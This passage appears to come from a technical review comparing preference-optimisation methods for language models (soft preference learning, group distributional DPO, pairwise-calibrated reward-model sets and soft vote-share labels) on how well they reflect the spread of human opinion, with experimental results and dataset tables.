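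Imai and colleagues also report larger log-probability margins for all the demographic groups they examined on PRISM, and describe this as preserving the preferences of subgroups. A larger margin means that the model ranks a group's chosen responses more firmly above the rejected ones, but not that its probabilities are closer to the group's vote shares. Past a certain point, increasing the margin moves the probabilities further from those shares. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method also assumes that people differ in how strongly they prefer better responses, not in which responses they consider better.

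### Separating spread from the reference model

Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, gives the policy's spread its own weight α. Their version of the DPO loss is

−log σ(αm − βm_ref)

where m and m_ref are the gaps between the two log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Setting α = β gives DPO, and setting β to zero gives CPO's preference term with α as its β.

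The experiments used ordinary preference data and Mistral 7B models, so any gain over DPO comes from the loss. At β = 0.1, α ranged from 0.1 to 1.1. Raising α made responses more varied. At equal quality, they were also more varied than responses from a DPO model sampled at a higher temperature. This held for all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. Temperature acts on each token separately, and temperatures above 1 soon produced non-words. Raising α flattens the distribution over whole responses and did not produce non-words, although quality eventually fell.

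The effect on accuracy depended on the number of attempts. DPO was best on easy and medium maths problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a tuned temperature by 4%. On the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA, DPO models were less well calibrated than the model they started from. A higher α brought the calibration error below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

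These gains fell well short of proportional representation. In the maths tests, α/β = 1.2 worked well throughout, but at β = 0.1 that ratio still gives the majority answer a probability of 0.999 when votes split 70–30. Slocum and colleagues found the best results between DPO and α = 1, the setting that reproduces the vote shares if the reference model favours neither answer.

Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four other models in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. The method raised variety above a DPO-style baseline on three of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, variety fell from 38.0 to 37.2, and the quality score assigned by GPT-4o fell from 7.8 to 6.7, below the untrained model's 7.7.

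They blame the instability on separating the two weights and propose two alternatives. But the offline form of one is algebraically the same loss, with α = 0.014 and β = 0.01. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 39.7 for variety and 7.3 for quality, so the settings must account for much of the difference. The other is CPO's preference term without the likelihood term, with β = 0.004. After one epoch at a very low learning rate, it had more variety than the baseline on all four models and slightly higher quality. When preferences between two answers split 70–30, this loss is lowest when their log-probabilities differ by 212 nats, so the variety probably depends on stopping early.

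### Predicting the spread of opinion first

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduce Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO, an abbreviation also used for geometric DPO) in *No Preference Left Behind*. In this method, the model first produces a token for a belief, such as a degree of agreement or a film rating, and then a text that expresses it.

The loss has two parts. The first fits the probabilities of the belief tokens to the group's distribution, using a KL divergence and a likelihood term. The second is DPO on the texts, with the chosen response's belief added to the prompt, so that a supporter's and an opponent's preferences belong to different prompts and no longer conflict.

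In their tests of ordinary DPO, the reward margin rose on pairs that favoured the most common belief, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs that favoured the least common one. A negative margin is not a fault in itself, because for two fixed responses the margin for a minority vote is the majority's margin with its sign reversed. On a 70–30 question, DPO's optimum gives a minority vote a reward margin of −0.85 at every β, including β = 1, where the policy can match the split exactly.

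The distance from real survey answers is better evidence. The target was each country's answers in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, which GPT-3.5 had paraphrased as chat prompts. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions.

| Distance from survey answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Group method |
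|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States, Pythia 2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, Pythia 2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, Pythia 2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved the models away from the human answers in every case, and the group method moved them closer. Yao and colleagues did not measure answer accuracy. The nearest equivalent is the share of responses that GPT-4o judged to express the stated belief. For the American data and Pythia, this share was 47% after both fine-tuning and DPO and 58% with the group method.

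The fit improves because the labels are richer and a supervised term in the loss uses them directly. Training with this term alone greatly reduced the distance from the target distribution, but training with the DPO term alone did not. In effect, the method learns the distribution through supervised learning and uses DPO only for the wording. It requires a separate model for each group and data with explicit beliefs, which most preference datasets lack.

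### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with a set of reward models, each of which ranks responses consistently. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of models that score A higher matches the share of annotators who prefer A. For example, seven of ten equally weighted models would score A higher if annotators split 70–30 in favour of A.

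In this design, developers would train one policy on each reward model and pick a policy at random for each request. DPO's sharpening is then harmless for such a question, because 70% of the answers are A even if every policy always gives the answer its reward model scores highest.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a set can reach an average squared error of ε with a number of models proportional only to 1/ε. In practice, they train the models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and then readjust the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models based on Llama 3 8B had lower error on new prompts than any single model that always votes for one side could achieve.

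That is a low bar, because a model that always votes for A on a 70–30 pair has a squared error of 0.09, while a single reward model that expresses its preference as a probability could predict 0.70 and have no error. The advantage of a set of reward models comes after reward learning, but the study did not train policies. It tested variety by having the reward models rank 100 responses to each prompt, and their rankings differed substantially.

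Halpern and colleagues chose not to report accuracy, so it is unknown whether it fell or rose. They argue that accuracy is meaningless when the task is to reproduce a split rather than predict a majority. The method needs vote shares as labels, and it multiplies training compute and storage by the number of models.

### The cost of vote shares

Since most preference datasets keep only one label per pair, Halpern and colleagues relied on four public datasets that have several.

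| Dataset | Pairs | Ratings per pair | Average share of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10, from models | 76% |

The only large dataset has ratings from models instead of people. The others have few ratings per pair, so their vote shares are imprecise. If people split 70–30 on a pair, four votes will be unanimous about a quarter of the time, and cDPO has no finite optimum when the votes are unanimous. Even with ten votes, the vote share has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

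cDPO does not strictly need repeated votes on the same pair. Its loss is the average over individual votes, so one vote on each of many similar questions can be enough, as with ordinary DPO. Geometric averaging needs an estimated vote share for each pair because its loss is not an average over votes. With one vote per pair, it reduces to ordinary DPO.

Labels from language models are cheaper, but they measure the model's confidence rather than how much people disagree. When PaLM 2-L rated the original pairs in three common datasets, most of its labels were between 0.95 and 1. One of those datasets was HH-RLHF, where human raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons. To obtain moderate labels, "Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels" had to construct closer pairs.
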